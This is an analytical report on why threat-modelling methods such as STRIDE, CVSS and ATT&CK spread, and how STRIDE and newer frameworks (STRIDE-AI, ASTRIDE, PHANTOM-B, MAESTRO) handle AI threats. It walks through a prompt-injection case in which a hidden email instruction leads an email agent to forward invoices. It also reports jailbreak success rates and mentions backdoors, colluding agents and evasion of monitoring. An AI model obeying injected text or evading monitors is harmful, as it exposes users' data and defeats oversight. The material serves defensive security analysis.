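The sociologist Everett Rogers identified five attributes that affect the uptake of new practices. A slide from 1998, *Questions addressed by evidence (Rogers)*, presents them as questions. Is the innovation better than what is already available (relative advantage)? Does it fit people's values, experience and needs (compatibility)? Is it easy to understand (complexity)? Can people try it on a small scale (trialability)? Can others see the results (observability)? The Open University defines the first two by how people perceive an innovation, so a method may spread because it looks better than the alternatives, whether or not it is.

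STRIDE is simple and easy to try, since a team can apply it to one diagram in an afternoon. Shostack's experience led him to expect that processes any intelligent and skilled engineer can use would spread further than those that need unusual skills. He noted that the demands of a method include training, setup, software and continuing time, and that human effort far outweighs the price of software. Microsoft had chosen data flow diagrams partly because they were easy to understand.

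All threat modelling has low observability. If it works, an attack fails or never happens, and it is hard to tell whether the method was the reason. This also makes relative advantage hard to judge.

When organisations can't tell what works, they may copy each other. In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become so alike. A forum post titled *We ask...why there is such startling homogeneity of organizational forms and practices* quotes the three pressures they identified. Coercive pressure comes from political influence and the need to appear legitimate. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, to which organisations typically respond by imitating others. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members tend to learn the same things. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*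 gives an example of coercive pressure. WNET, a public television station in New York, depended on government money that the Reagan administration had cut, and felt pressure to conform to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington.

A method can become popular through network effects or through imitation. Network effects give each adopter a practical benefit from the others' use, such as a better tool, while an organisation that imitates may gain only the safety of doing what everybody else does. An organisation that gains only that safety has little reason to use the method well. *A World of Standards but not a Standard World* (Timmermans and Epstein, 2010) cites research showing that organisations sometimes comply with legal mandates only as a ritual. A rule that requires a threat model may therefore produce documents that nobody uses.

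### One standard, many uses

People can also cooperate through a standard without agreeing on what it is for. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) examines a natural history museum in Berkeley between 1907 and 1939. The museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, needed specimens from amateur collectors, money from a wealthy patron and support from university administrators, who had different reasons for taking part. They could work together because Grinnell wrote precise instructions for collecting and describing specimens, and because the groups shared what the paper calls boundary objects. These are flexible enough for each group to adapt to its own needs but stable enough for all of them to recognise. They can be repositories, ideal types, areas with common boundaries or standardised forms.

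The idea is easy to apply too broadly. Star (2010) complained in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* that later writers had concentrated on its flexibility and neglected the rest, including how people move between a loose shared version of an object and a more precise local one. The phrase "threat model" is flexible in Star's sense, but two teams that use it differently may simply misunderstand each other.

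Local users also change the standards they adopt. Timmermans and Marc Berg studied a protocol for treating cancer and another for resuscitating patients. Each worked only because many people fitted it into their existing routines and changed it in the process. Something similar happened at Microsoft, where the Security Development Lifecycle required threat models of "all new features and the product as a whole". Shostack gives this wording as one reason many teams drew their diagrams one feature at a time, which he presents as an unexpected consequence of the rule.

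Timmermans and Epstein think voluntary standards need incentives to spread. Governments can require them, manufacturers can build them into tools, and third parties can attach payments to them. Statistical significance testing, for instance, spread through sociology largely because software packages included it. The winning standard may be a compromise, the choice of the most powerful party or what most people were already doing. It need not be the cheapest, safest or most advanced option unless efficiency or safety is the explicit aim.

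### Three references with known faults

The OWASP Top 10 is a short list of the most serious kinds of security flaw in web applications. OWASP first published it in 2003 and has revised it every few years. It is free, and a developer can read it in about an hour. Early versions of the payment-card industry's security rules, which bind businesses that handle card data, required developers to follow secure coding guidelines "such as" OWASP's. The flaws listed in those rules closely matched the Top 10 of the time. A shop that wanted to accept cards therefore had a commercial reason to care about the list, although the rules allowed other guidelines and later versions named several.

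OWASP describes the Top 10 as an awareness document and directs people who need testable requirements to a separate publication. The categories are broad, and ten is an arbitrary number. For the 2021 edition, OWASP drew eight categories from data contributed by testing firms and others, and two from a survey of practitioners. Testing data over-represents flaws that testers already know how to find, and OWASP included the survey to correct for this.

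CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, began as a project of a council that advised the US president on infrastructure. An association of incident-response teams called FIRST has maintained it since 2005. A person scoring a flaw chooses among defined options, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network or needs physical access. In version 3.1, when an attack does not spread beyond the authority of the vulnerable component, the calculation is:

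impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

exploitability = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

*C*, *I* and *A* measure the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The other four represent the attacker's access, the difficulty of the attack, the privileges needed and whether a user must act. If there is any impact, the score is the sum of the two results, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place.

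CVSS gives a score of 9.8, or "critical", to a flaw that anybody can exploit easily over a network and that causes a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Impact contributes about 5.87 to that score and exploitability about 3.89. If the scorer decides that a victim must first click on something, exploitability falls to about 2.84 and the score to 8.8, which is "high". CVSS defines its options much better than DREAD did, but a single disputed judgement can still change the label. Its weights also rest on experts' judgements, although they look precise. The base score measures severity rather than risk, because it ignores whether anybody is attacking the flaw.

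Most people who use CVSS never do this calculation. The US government's National Vulnerability Database publishes scores and scanning products display them, so using them takes almost no effort. The payment-card industry also relies on CVSS, and a business generally fails the industry's external scan if it has a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. This cut-off creates the same threshold problem that Microsoft had with DREAD, but CVSS has a permanent body to revise it, and many organisations already depend on its scores.

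The sponsor of MITRE ATT&CK, by contrast, is a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. MITRE released the catalogue of attack techniques free to the public in 2015. Each technique has a number, such as T1566 for phishing. An analyst can look up one technique without studying the rest, and vendors label their products' alerts with the same numbers. Since 2018, MITRE has also imitated known groups of attackers in public evaluations of security products. MITRE does not rank the products, but vendors advertise their results, which gives them a reason to adopt the catalogue's terms. Vendors' support can weaken, as when Microsoft and two other large vendors stayed out of the 2025 round.

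ATT&CK mainly covers behaviour that somebody has observed and reported, so new kinds of attack are missing at first. Beyer adds that ATT&CK does not describe what a particular system has to protect. For example, it catalogues attacks on the tools that build and release software, but it doesn't show who has authority over a particular company's releases. These limits matter less to its main users, who are trying to detect attacks.

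CVSS and ATT&CK are both good examples of boundary objects. CVSS is a standardised form that a researcher fills in and an administrator uses to decide what to fix first. ATT&CK is a repository. One team picks attacks from it to imitate, and another picks attacks to detect.

### OCTAVE, Trike and PASTA

Specialists know all three of these methods, but none has become the usual choice of software teams.

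OCTAVE had a respectable sponsor in the Software Engineering Institute, where it originated. It starts with the information an organisation considers critical and where that information is kept, and it involves operational staff as well as system architects. Beyer regards this as a strength but calls the method "workshop-heavy" and finds it hard to combine with technical analysis of attacks. A later version, OCTAVE Allegro, is more streamlined. OCTAVE has a low profile among programmers partly because it was designed for organisations assessing their risks.

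Trike, a small open-source project, is more rigorous than STRIDE in how it identifies threats. The analyst records in a table which actors may create, read, update or delete each asset, and the method derives threats from the table automatically. It also requires a decision about what level of risk is acceptable. However, it derives only elevation of privilege and denial of service, two of STRIDE's six categories. According to Beyer, it depends on its tooling and has had little maintenance, so a team that adopts it runs some risk that its developers will lose interest.

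PASTA was developed by security consultants, and the firm of one of them still promotes it. Its seven stages are:

1. define the business objectives;
2. define the technical scope;
3. break the application into parts;
4. analyse threats;
5. analyse vulnerabilities and weaknesses;
6. model attacks;
7. analyse risk and impact.

Beyer praises PASTA for connecting technical threats to their effect on the business but describes it as heavyweight and dependent on expertise. A team has to complete three stages before it starts analysing threats. This may be worthwhile for a bank with a security department, but it is a lot to ask of a small development team close to a release.

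### Quality, effort or sponsorship?

| Method | Main sponsor | Effort before a first useful result | What carried it | A known fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 | Non-profit with volunteers | About an hour's reading | Payment-card rules | Broad categories, partly based on what testers can find |
| CVSS | US advisory council, then FIRST | Almost none for readers | Vulnerability databases and scanners | One judgement can change the severity label |
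| ATT&CK | MITRE | Looking up one technique | Security products and public evaluations | Little help with unfamiliar attacks or designs |
| OCTAVE | Software Engineering Institute | A series of workshops | The institute's own publications | Hard to combine with technical analysis |
| Trike | Small open-source project | A full table of permissions | Its own tool | Derives only two kinds of threat |
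| PASTA | Security consultants | Three preparatory stages | Consultants and a book | Needs a lot of expertise |

Quality is a poor explanation for which methods become the reference. The successful methods all have serious faults, and Trike and PASTA each do something useful that STRIDE does not. Still, a method probably has to be good enough not to embarrass the people who rely on it, as the end of DREAD at Microsoft suggests.

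Sponsorship is not enough to make a method the reference. OCTAVE and DREAD both faded, although the Software Engineering Institute backed OCTAVE and Microsoft backed DREAD. A sponsor does seem important for keeping a method maintained, as Trike's history suggests. CVSS and ATT&CK would be much less useful if nobody updated them.

Ease of use fits the table best, particularly how little effort a method takes to produce a first result. Microsoft offers a rough comparison under a single sponsor, since it replaced much longer methods with a four-step one. However, Shostack ran the programme and preferred simple methods, so this was not a clean experiment. Ease of use also cannot explain why the payment-card industry chose OWASP's list or why databases publish CVSS scores. Other organisations built these methods into something people already had to use, which never happens for many easy methods.

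The cases are also a biased sample because they include only methods people remember. Even OCTAVE, Trike and PASTA were successful enough to appear in surveys. Hundreds of short, free checklists may have vanished without anyone recording them. If so, ease of use would look like a cause of success even if it made no difference. Being named in a rule or included in a product is evidence of a method's reach, but it doesn't measure how many people apply the method to their own systems. Arthur adds that when early accidents decide a contest, it is a mistake to explain the result by the winner's superiority.

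A fairer test of the theories is to list the conditions first, then apply them to frameworks that could still either become the reference or fade. No single condition below is essential. For example, the published account of Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle required threat modelling without naming STRIDE. The last condition is also more a symptom of success than a cause. But if one AI framework meets most of these conditions and its rivals meet few, the theories predict that it will become the reference, and if it does not, the theories have failed.

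| Condition | Where to look | Explanation that predicts it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer with two hours' training can get a useful first result | Trials with novices; number of steps before the first threat | Diffusion of innovations (complexity, trialability) |
| The results fit the diagrams, bug trackers and reports that teams already use | The documents it produces | Diffusion of innovations (compatibility); local adaptation |
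| Widely used tools from other suppliers include it | Default settings and templates | Indirect network effects |
| Different organisations exchange its labels or scores | Security advisories, databases and test reports | Direct network effects; boundary objects |
| People independent of its authors teach it or ask for it by name | Courses, examinations and job advertisements | Lock-in through skills; normative pressure |
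| A rule, contract or major customer names it, at least as an example | Regulations, tender documents and questionnaires | Coercive pressure |
| A body with continuing funds has revised it in response to outside criticism | Version history | Increasing returns from use; local adaptation |
| Newer frameworks publish crosswalks to it | Which framework maps itself to which | Network effects (small networks seek compatibility) |

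## How has STRIDE been adapted for AI systems?

STRIDE already had textbooks, tools and trained users when people came to need a threat modelling method for language models, so many started from it. Microsoft and two pairs of academics reinterpreted its six letters for AI, and another group added a seventh. Shostack left STRIDE unchanged and wrote a second mnemonic to use with it. One small example system can show what each approach changes.

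### An email assistant and its 40 prompts

Suppose a company builds an assistant that reads a user's email, answers questions about it and sends replies. Its data flow diagram has two external entities, the user and outside correspondents. It has two processes: the agent, which contains the language model, and the mail tool that the agent uses to fetch and send messages. The only data store is the agent's memory. Seven data flows connect these elements:

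1. requests from the user to the agent;
2. answers from the agent to the user;
3. commands from the agent to the mail tool;
4. fetched messages from the mail tool to the agent;
5. incoming email from correspondents to the mail tool;
6. outgoing email from the mail tool to correspondents;
7. a two-way flow between the agent and its memory.

STRIDE per element considers only the threats that usually affect each type of element. It gives 4 prompts for the external entities, 12 for the processes, 3 for the memory and 21 for the data flows. At five minutes per prompt, these 40 prompts take three hours and 20 minutes. Software can produce longer lists. *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes a tool that generated 96 threats for one system. The post's author found the list helpful but repetitive.

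The count also depends on how the team draws the language model. In *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, Nagaraja and Bahsi drew it as a process because they ran it themselves and it actively helped plan answers. If they had called a provider's model over the internet, they would have drawn it as an external entity and considered only spoofing and repudiation. In the email assistant, moving the model to a provider adds one external entity and two data flows, which raises the total to 48 prompts.

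Suppose a stranger sends the user an email with a hidden instruction for the agent to forward the user's latest invoices to the sender. When the user asks for a summary of the day's mail, the agent reads the instruction and follows it. This attack, called prompt injection, partly fits every STRIDE category.

| Letter | Where the attack fits | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | The stranger's text passes for an instruction from the user | The email comes from the stranger's real address, so authentication succeeds |
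| Tampering | The text changes what the agent does, and can corrupt its memory if the agent saves it | Nobody altered the email on its way, so an integrity check succeeds |
| Repudiation | The log shows only that the agent sent the invoices for the user | The attack works whether or not anybody denies anything |
| Information disclosure | Private invoices reach a stranger | Encryption does not help, because the agent is entitled to read them |
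| Denial of service | A different instruction could make the agent delete the user's mail | This one leaves the service running |
| Elevation of privilege | A stranger gains the ability to send mail from the user's account | The agent uses only permissions that it already had |

STRIDE's letters describe the results of the attack better than its cause, so it is harder to work out the defence from the letter. The attack can succeed even when authentication, integrity checks and encryption all work perfectly. Authorisation is more useful, because a team can limit the damage by requiring the user's approval before the agent sends anything.

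Nagaraja and Bahsi classified prompt injection as tampering and identified it in both the data flow from the user and the model itself. They considered this useful because each has its own defence. Security staff can filter the incoming text, while data scientists can train the model to reject improper prompts.

### New meanings for the six letters

Microsoft published *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) in November 2019, before most companies were using language models. The guidance describes eleven attacks on machine learning systems and lists "traditional parallels" for each, the familiar security problems closest to it.

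| Attack | What the attacker does | Traditional parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted misclassification | Alters an input so that the model puts it in the wrong class | Remote elevation of privilege |
| Indiscriminate data poisoning | Ruins the quality of the training data | Authenticated denial of service |
| Model inversion | Recovers private training data through queries | Covert information disclosure |
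| Model stealing | Copies a model through legitimate queries | Read-only tampering, or information disclosure |
| Membership inference | Finds out whether a record was in the training data | A privacy issue |
| Backdoored model | Trains a model for a customer and hides a flaw in it | A compromised supplier or software update |

Six of the eleven attacks parallel at least one STRIDE category. The other five are a privacy issue, a form of abuse and three kinds of compromised supplier or software. The six matches are loose. One entry, "read-only tampering", is nearly a contradiction because tampering means changing something, and Marshall and colleagues put a question mark after it.

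None of the eleven threats is prompt injection. The closest is "neural net reprogramming", in which a crafted query makes a model perform a task its creator did not intend. The recommended defences include authenticating customers and closing offenders' accounts. These two measures would not stop an attacker who injects a prompt by emailing the assistant's user, because that attacker does not need an account.

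Microsoft also told teams to assume that attackers had compromised their training data and its suppliers, and presented this as a new way of viewing trust boundaries. In Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), Shostack found this puzzling because he thought a team that included its training data in the diagram would find those boundaries anyway. He also questioned one of Microsoft's examples, in which an attacker with no special privileges adds noise to an X-ray image and changes the diagnosis. When he sketched the system, he saw that the attacker would need permission to put the altered image back into the hospital's records.

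He accepted that knowledge was a problem, and would not expect analysts using STRIDE to discover this kind of attack "without special training". He left open whether to treat the new attacks as subsets of STRIDE or write a new model, and was trying the subsets in his online classes.

Lara Mauri and Ernesto Damiani objected that Microsoft had not defined the security properties behind the threats. In the first framework called *STRIDE-AI*, published in 2021, they redefined all six properties. Integrity, for example, means that unauthorised parties cannot change or add to any information used or generated during a model's life cycle. Contaminating training data by adding records therefore counts as tampering, even if the attacker leaves existing records unchanged.

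Their definition of confidentiality is more mathematical. Suppose that *F* is a model trained on a data set *f*, and *e* is one record in *f*. Now replace *e* with a random record *r* and train a second model, *F*′, on the new data set:

*f*′ = *f* − {*e*} + {*r*}

*F* is confidential if observing it reveals no more about *e* than observing *F*′ would. For example, if *e* is a patient's medical record, querying the hospital's model should reveal no more about the patient than querying a model without that record would.

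To apply the method, an analyst lists the system's assets, decides which security properties each one needs, and identifies the threats to those properties. Mauri and Damiani demonstrated this on a European renewable energy company that used sensor readings from power stations to predict failures. The training data needed authenticity and integrity, so the threats were spoofing and tampering. The devices that collected the readings also signed them, which ruled out some ways of injecting false data. However, the company added the labels later, on its own platform, so the signatures would not stop an attacker from switching them. Mauri and Damiani then ranked the two threats with DREAD, which they noted can give inconsistent results, and scored spoofing 4.0 and tampering 4.4.

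Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, added a preparatory stage from safety engineering called failure mode and effects analysis. A team using the method first lists what each asset is supposed to do, what it depends on and how it could fail, then maps the failures to STRIDE threats. This helps with assets such as validation data, whose failures may not be obvious to a security specialist. It also makes the method much longer than the four steps Microsoft settled on. Khalifa University's research portal lists 36 citations for the paper, but these don't show whether anyone has used the method.

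The 2021 definitions don't suit the email assistant well. Authorisation means that only authorised parties can give the model inputs and receive its outputs. Anybody can send the user an email, so the assistant violates this property whenever it reads a stranger's message, however harmless. The definition can be used to identify the route of the attack, but not to tell an attack from normal use.

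### Two frameworks called STRIDE-AI

In May 2026, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz published a separate framework, also called *STRIDE-AI*. It matches each letter of STRIDE to a type of attack, whereas Mauri and Damiani redefined the property that an attack violates.

| Letter | Property in the 2021 framework | Threat in the 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | An output verifiably comes from the model | An attacker imitates a trusted model to collect users' prompts |
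| Tampering | Outsiders cannot change or add to the model's information | An attacker poisons the training data or the model |
| Repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced an output | Nobody can trace an output to its source |
| Information disclosure | Using the model reveals only its input and output | An attacker recovers training data through queries |
| Denial of service | The model's outputs are useful and not just noise | Expensive queries exhaust the computing resources |
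| Elevation of privilege | Only authorised parties can use the model | A prompt bypasses the model's safety training |

The 2021 and 2026 frameworks agree about poisoned training data but differ on other threats. If a paying customer persuades a chatbot to ignore its safety training, the 2026 framework counts this as elevation of privilege. The 2021 framework doesn't, because the customer has permission to use the model. An assessor who reports "an elevation of privilege threat under STRIDE-AI" could therefore mean either of two unrelated problems. The hidden instruction in the email assistant is also elevation of privilege in the 2026 framework, which classifies indirect prompt injection as a way of bypassing safety training.

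Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz do not cite Mauri and Damiani, so they may not have known that the name was already in use. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) does cite the 2021 framework, with the right names in its reference list, but attributes it to "Zhou et al." in the text. Its comparison table also gives the 2021 and 2022 papers separate rows, as if they described different methods.

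Nobody controls the name "STRIDE-AI", which is a problem for any framework that might become a standard. A contract that required "STRIDE-AI" would be ambiguous, and a survey of its users would combine those of both frameworks. Shostack asked people in 2020 to name and version these models so that others could discuss them precisely. STRIDE had fewer such problems because one company taught it for years before many variants appeared.

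### What an 80% to 15% drop measures

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried their framework on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails, so it faced much the same threat as the email assistant. They assembled 50 hostile prompts, ten in each of five categories, and ran each one three times because the model's answers varied. They counted an attack as successful if the chatbot left its intended role, revealed its hidden instructions or produced prohibited content. They then removed formatting code from the retrieved documents, put tags around the text to mark it as email, and tested the chatbot again.

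| Type of attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Direct jailbreak | 70% | 10% |
| Instruction split into fragments | 90% | 20% |
| Manipulated context | 80% | 15% |
| Role play | 85% | 20% |
| Instruction hidden in a document | 75% | 10% |
| Overall | 80% | 15% |

Thirty runs per category cannot produce exactly 85%, 75% or 15%, so some of the figures must be rounded. The drop is still large, but the study describes no attempt to design new attacks to get past the defences, as a real attacker probably would.

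The result is evidence for the two changes but not for the framework, because the chatbot would have improved by the same amount whatever method had suggested them. The study would support STRIDE-AI only if the framework led people to threats or defences they would otherwise miss. Hidden instructions were already well known, and Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz cite a 2023 paper about them. A proper test would give several teams the same design, have some use STRIDE-AI and others use plain STRIDE or no framework, and compare the threats they found. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that relying on one sandbox study is a major limitation.

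### A seventh letter

ASTRIDE, published in December 2025, keeps STRIDE's six categories and adds a seventh, A, for "AI Agent-Specific Attacks". The new category covers prompt injection, unsafe tool use, and attacks that poison an agent's context or memory or subvert its reasoning. Bandara and colleagues designed ASTRIDE for an automated system in which several AI models read a diagram and another combines their findings.

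Their examples place prompt injection in the component that processes prompts, poisoned context in the memory, and unsafe tool use in the component that runs tools. In the email assistant these are the agent, the memory and the mail tool, so the extra letter adds three prompts, for a total of 43. It also gives the hidden instruction an obvious category, so the team doesn't have to argue over whether it is tampering or elevation of privilege.

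The drawback of adding A is that it stands for the kind of system under attack, while the other letters stand for things that go wrong. It has no matching security property, and it overlaps with the old letters, since poisoning an agent's memory is also tampering with a data store. A team that knows nothing about attacks on agents will not learn much from the letter alone, so it also needs the list of examples.

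The evidence for ASTRIDE is thin. Bandara and colleagues trained their models on about 1,200 computer-generated diagrams, with a sixth held back for testing. They show how the models' errors changed during training, and note signs that the models were fitting the training examples too closely. They also show a few diagrams in which the models found more threats after training. They conclude that ASTRIDE "significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification", but give no figures for how many threats it missed or wrongly reported. They also did not test whether people find more threats with ASTRIDE's seven categories than with STRIDE's six.

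### A companion for the language model

Shostack once leaned towards extending STRIDE. In Shostack + Associates' *Strategy for threat modeling AI*, he suggested first asking whether a company trains a model, operates one or calls someone else's, and then using structures like STRIDE to ask what AI changes. By July 2026 he preferred a separate tool. In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) offers eight prompts for the parts of a system that contain a language model, and tells teams to keep using STRIDE for the whole system.

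| Prompt | What can go wrong | Question for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The model follows text that should be data | Can a stranger's email make the agent send or delete mail? |
| Hallucination | The output conflicts with facts, mathematics or common sense | What if the agent invents a deadline? |
| Anthropomorphisation | People credit the model with human understanding or motives | Is the team relying on the agent to feel bound by its instructions? |
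| Non-explainability | Nobody can say why the model gave an answer | Could anyone explain why a summary left out an urgent message? |
| Training issues | Poor or poisoned data has shaped the model | What does the team know about how the provider trained it? |
| Over-reliance | People accept the model's results without checking | Can the agent send mail without the user's approval? |
| Missing security engineering | The team neglects ordinary security work | Has anyone restricted what the mail tool can do? |
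| Biases | The model treats some groups unfairly | Does the agent rank some people's messages as less important? |

Only the agent contains a language model, so PHANTOM-B adds eight prompts to STRIDE's 40. The first leads the analyst directly to the hidden instruction, without having to decide which security property it violates. The prompts on over-reliance and missing security engineering lead to the agent's power to send mail unsupervised, which makes the attack serious. The anthropomorphisation prompt covers the tempting but weak defence of telling the agent to ignore instructions in emails and expecting it to comply as a conscientious employee would.

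Several of the other prompts concern failures that need no attacker. Kohnfelder and Garg's original definition of threats included such events, but no STRIDE category leads a team to look for them. *The Pentagon, China, AI and PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) discusses a CNN report that a US military analyst used a chatbot that misidentified the cargo on a Chinese ship. Aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered the mistake. Shostack argues that the over-reliance prompt could have led somebody to add a checkpoint, such as asking whether the analyst had verified the key facts. The case illustrates a type of failure that STRIDE misses, but Shostack chose it after the event, so it cannot show that a team using PHANTOM-B would have prevented the mistake.

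Shostack deliberately kept the framework narrow. It is for people who call a model, whether a provider hosts it or they run it themselves, and it leaves out threats that only those who train models can address. It contains no defences, because they change faster than the threats. It favours practical problems over coverage of academic research. Like STRIDE, it is a set of prompts for finding threats, and some threats may be hard to assign to one prompt. In *Why PHANTOM-B?*, Shostack says a team can apply it to any language model deployment in under an hour, which is plausible because there are only eight prompts.

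The white paper compares PHANTOM-B with six alternatives, including a risk analysis from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a larger OWASP resource called the AI Exchange, and Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF). The "threat uniqueness" rating measures how far a tool avoids repeating threats that it or another framework already covers.

| Tool | Best suited to | Effort to learn | Effort to use | Threat uniqueness | Detail |
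|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHANTOM-B | Users of language models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| ATLAS | Users of language models | High | High | Medium | High |
| BIML risk analysis | Trainers of language models | High | High | High | High |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Data scientists | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| OWASP Top 10 | Developers | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| Google SAIF | Language model engineers | Medium | Low | High | High |
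| MAESTRO | Not evaluated | Very high | High | Not evaluated | Not evaluated |

Shostack assigned these ratings himself and does not describe any trials behind them. PHANTOM-B is the only tool with low effort in both columns, although he concedes that it has little detail. MAESTRO gets the worst rating for effort to learn because it does not follow Shostack's own Four Question Framework. The table also has no evaluation of which threats MAESTRO covers. The table is best read as an explanation of what Shostack was trying to achieve.

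Shostack has a commercial interest in the result. His company sells training and consulting, and the page announcing PHANTOM-B advertised a paid course on threat modelling with AI. A partner sells the eight prompts on wallet cards, according to Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling LLMs* (2026). Adrienne Dandy, who writes for the company's blog, presents the framework alongside the forthcoming second edition of his textbook in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*. The white paper illustrates prompt injection with a hidden comment on the company's website asking language models to recommend his courses.

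Having something to gain from promoting PHANTOM-B does not count against the method, since Microsoft also had something to gain from promoting STRIDE. PHANTOM-B itself is free, and its Creative Commons licence lets anyone adapt it. The greater problem is that Shostack says his company "developed and validated" it with large cloud providers and banks, but does not name them or publish what they found.

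### Does STRIDE fail for agents?

The security firm Bishop Fox argues that an AI agent does not fit any one element type in the data-flow diagrams used with STRIDE, because it acts as a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026) adds that the same agent may be a trusted insider to one process and a hostile outsider to another.

*Securing Agentic AI* (2025) contends that STRIDE does not model an agent's reasoning or emergent behaviour well, and cannot treat the agent's memory and planning as separate parts. Microsoft, in newer advice on AI threat modelling, argues that AI systems can be attacked in ways that "do not map cleanly to classic threat models" because they blend instructions and data.

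STRIDE's defenders reply that its diagrams and categories still work, and that people lack only knowledge of the new threats. Shostack maintains that data flow diagrams need no extension for language models or the servers that connect them to tools. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary symbols to diagram a real product that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. The diagram contains 10 processes (three of them using language models), 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. The researchers nevertheless consider STRIDE insufficient for the risks of generative AI.

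STRIDE doesn't supply a list of specific attacks, so Nagaraja and Bahsi first compiled one from ATLAS, the OWASP Top 10 and conventional security. They then used STRIDE to decide where each attack could occur in their health system. The threats they found included prompt injection, which was already on their list.

STRIDE already applies all six of its threat categories to a process, so also calling the agent a data store or an actor adds no new ones. This weakens the argument about multiple roles. How far the rest of the system should trust the agent does change, because once the email assistant's agent has read a stranger's message, it may be acting for the stranger. A team can draw a trust boundary between the agent and the mail tool in an ordinary diagram, and treat every command that crosses it as suspect. Bishop Fox similarly suggests treating agents as possible insider threats.

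Its own examples also limit the claim. In the simplest, an agent looks up travel details in an internal database, and the firm finds that replacing the agent with an ordinary program would not materially change the threats. In a more complex example, an agent has permission to alter a database of travel approvals. The firm assigns this to a layer of MAESTRO but accepts that it also counts as tampering under STRIDE, and it recommends using both frameworks.

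A more serious objection to STRIDE concerns attacks that depend on a sequence of events. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a scanning tool that began with a variant of STRIDE. Conventional scanners could flag a line of code that ran a command, but the danger was that a language model chose the command after reading untrusted text.

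The same is true of the email assistant. The hidden instruction passes through four data flows and both processes, which together account for 24 of the 40 prompts. Each step can look acceptable, because the mail tool should deliver email and the agent should read it and be able to send replies. None of the 24 prompts covers what happens when the steps combine. STRIDE had this limitation before it was applied to AI. In Microsoft's 2006 example, the STRIDE analysis missed the repeated sales claim, which was found only with threat trees. Both frameworks called STRIDE-AI include tree diagrams that can record such a sequence, but ASTRIDE's extra letter and PHANTOM-B's eight prompts don't direct a team to trace one.

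Microsoft no longer presents STRIDE as the obvious choice for AI. Neither its newer advice nor *Complete AI threat modeling*, its page of recommended practices, mentions STRIDE. That page refers teams whose generative AI handles sensitive data to the 2019 guidance, and teams building agents that use tools to an OWASP list of threats.

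## What is MAESTRO, and how has it spread?

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) is a framework for threat modelling AI agents. It starts from the parts of a system, whereas STRIDE starts from types of threat. In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Huang (2025) divides an agent system into seven layers, lists threats to each, and tells analysts to look for attacks that cross between layers. The Cloud Security Alliance published the post on its blog on 6 February 2025. Ken Huang co-chairs the Alliance's AI safety working groups and runs DistributedApps.ai, a generative AI training and consulting firm.

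### What Huang found missing in older frameworks

Huang compared six existing frameworks and concluded that none was enough for AI agents without additions. One of them, VAST, is built around automation and fast development cycles.

| Framework | Strength, according to Huang | Weakness for AI agents, according to Huang |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | An easy starting point for common threats | No categories for attacks on machine learning or for interacting agents |
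| PASTA | Ranks threats by their effect on the business | Complex, with no detailed guidance on AI |
| LINDDUN | Systematic about privacy | Leaves out other security threats |
| OCTAVE | Fits an organisation's wider risk management | Too general for specific AI threats |
| Trike | A structured model of the system, with risk assessment | Does not reach the agent's inner workings |
| VAST | Suits repeated, rapid development | Too simple for complex interactions between agents |

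He sorted the missing threats into four groups. The first comes from autonomy, because an agent may act unpredictably or pursue the wrong goal, like a corrupted trading agent that maximises losses. The second consists of attacks on machine learning, such as poisoning training data and stealing models. The third comes from interaction between agents, which can collude, for example to manipulate prices, or exploit each other's weaknesses. The fourth concerns the whole system, which may be hard to audit and may depend on compromised models or libraries from outside suppliers.

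Some of these complaints fault a framework for not being a different kind of framework. LINDDUN is a privacy method, and STRIDE is a set of prompts, not a list of attacks. Huang's point about interaction is stronger, because a team that applies STRIDE to one element at a time gets no prompt to consider two agents that secretly cooperate. However, he argued from descriptions of the six frameworks and did not test them on a system.

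### Seven layers, 50 threats and six steps

Huang lists 50 threats in all, and more than a quarter of them belong to the top layer.

| Layer | What it covers | Threats listed | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The AI model itself | 6 | Inputs crafted to fool the model; a hidden trigger inside it |
| 2. Data operations | Databases, document retrieval and other data that agents use | 6 | Poisoned data; theft of stored data |
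| 3. Agent frameworks | The toolkits that developers use to build agents | 6 | Malicious code in a library; inputs that the toolkit fails to check |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The servers and cloud services that run the agents | 6 | Malicious code in the packaged software; hijacked computing power |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Testing, logging and monitoring | 6 | Sensitive data in logs; false monitoring data that hides an incident |
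| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that apply to every other layer | 7 | An attacker evades an AI security agent or poisons its data |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The setting in which agents meet users, businesses and other agents | 13 | A malicious agent poses as a legitimate one; an agent misuses its tools |

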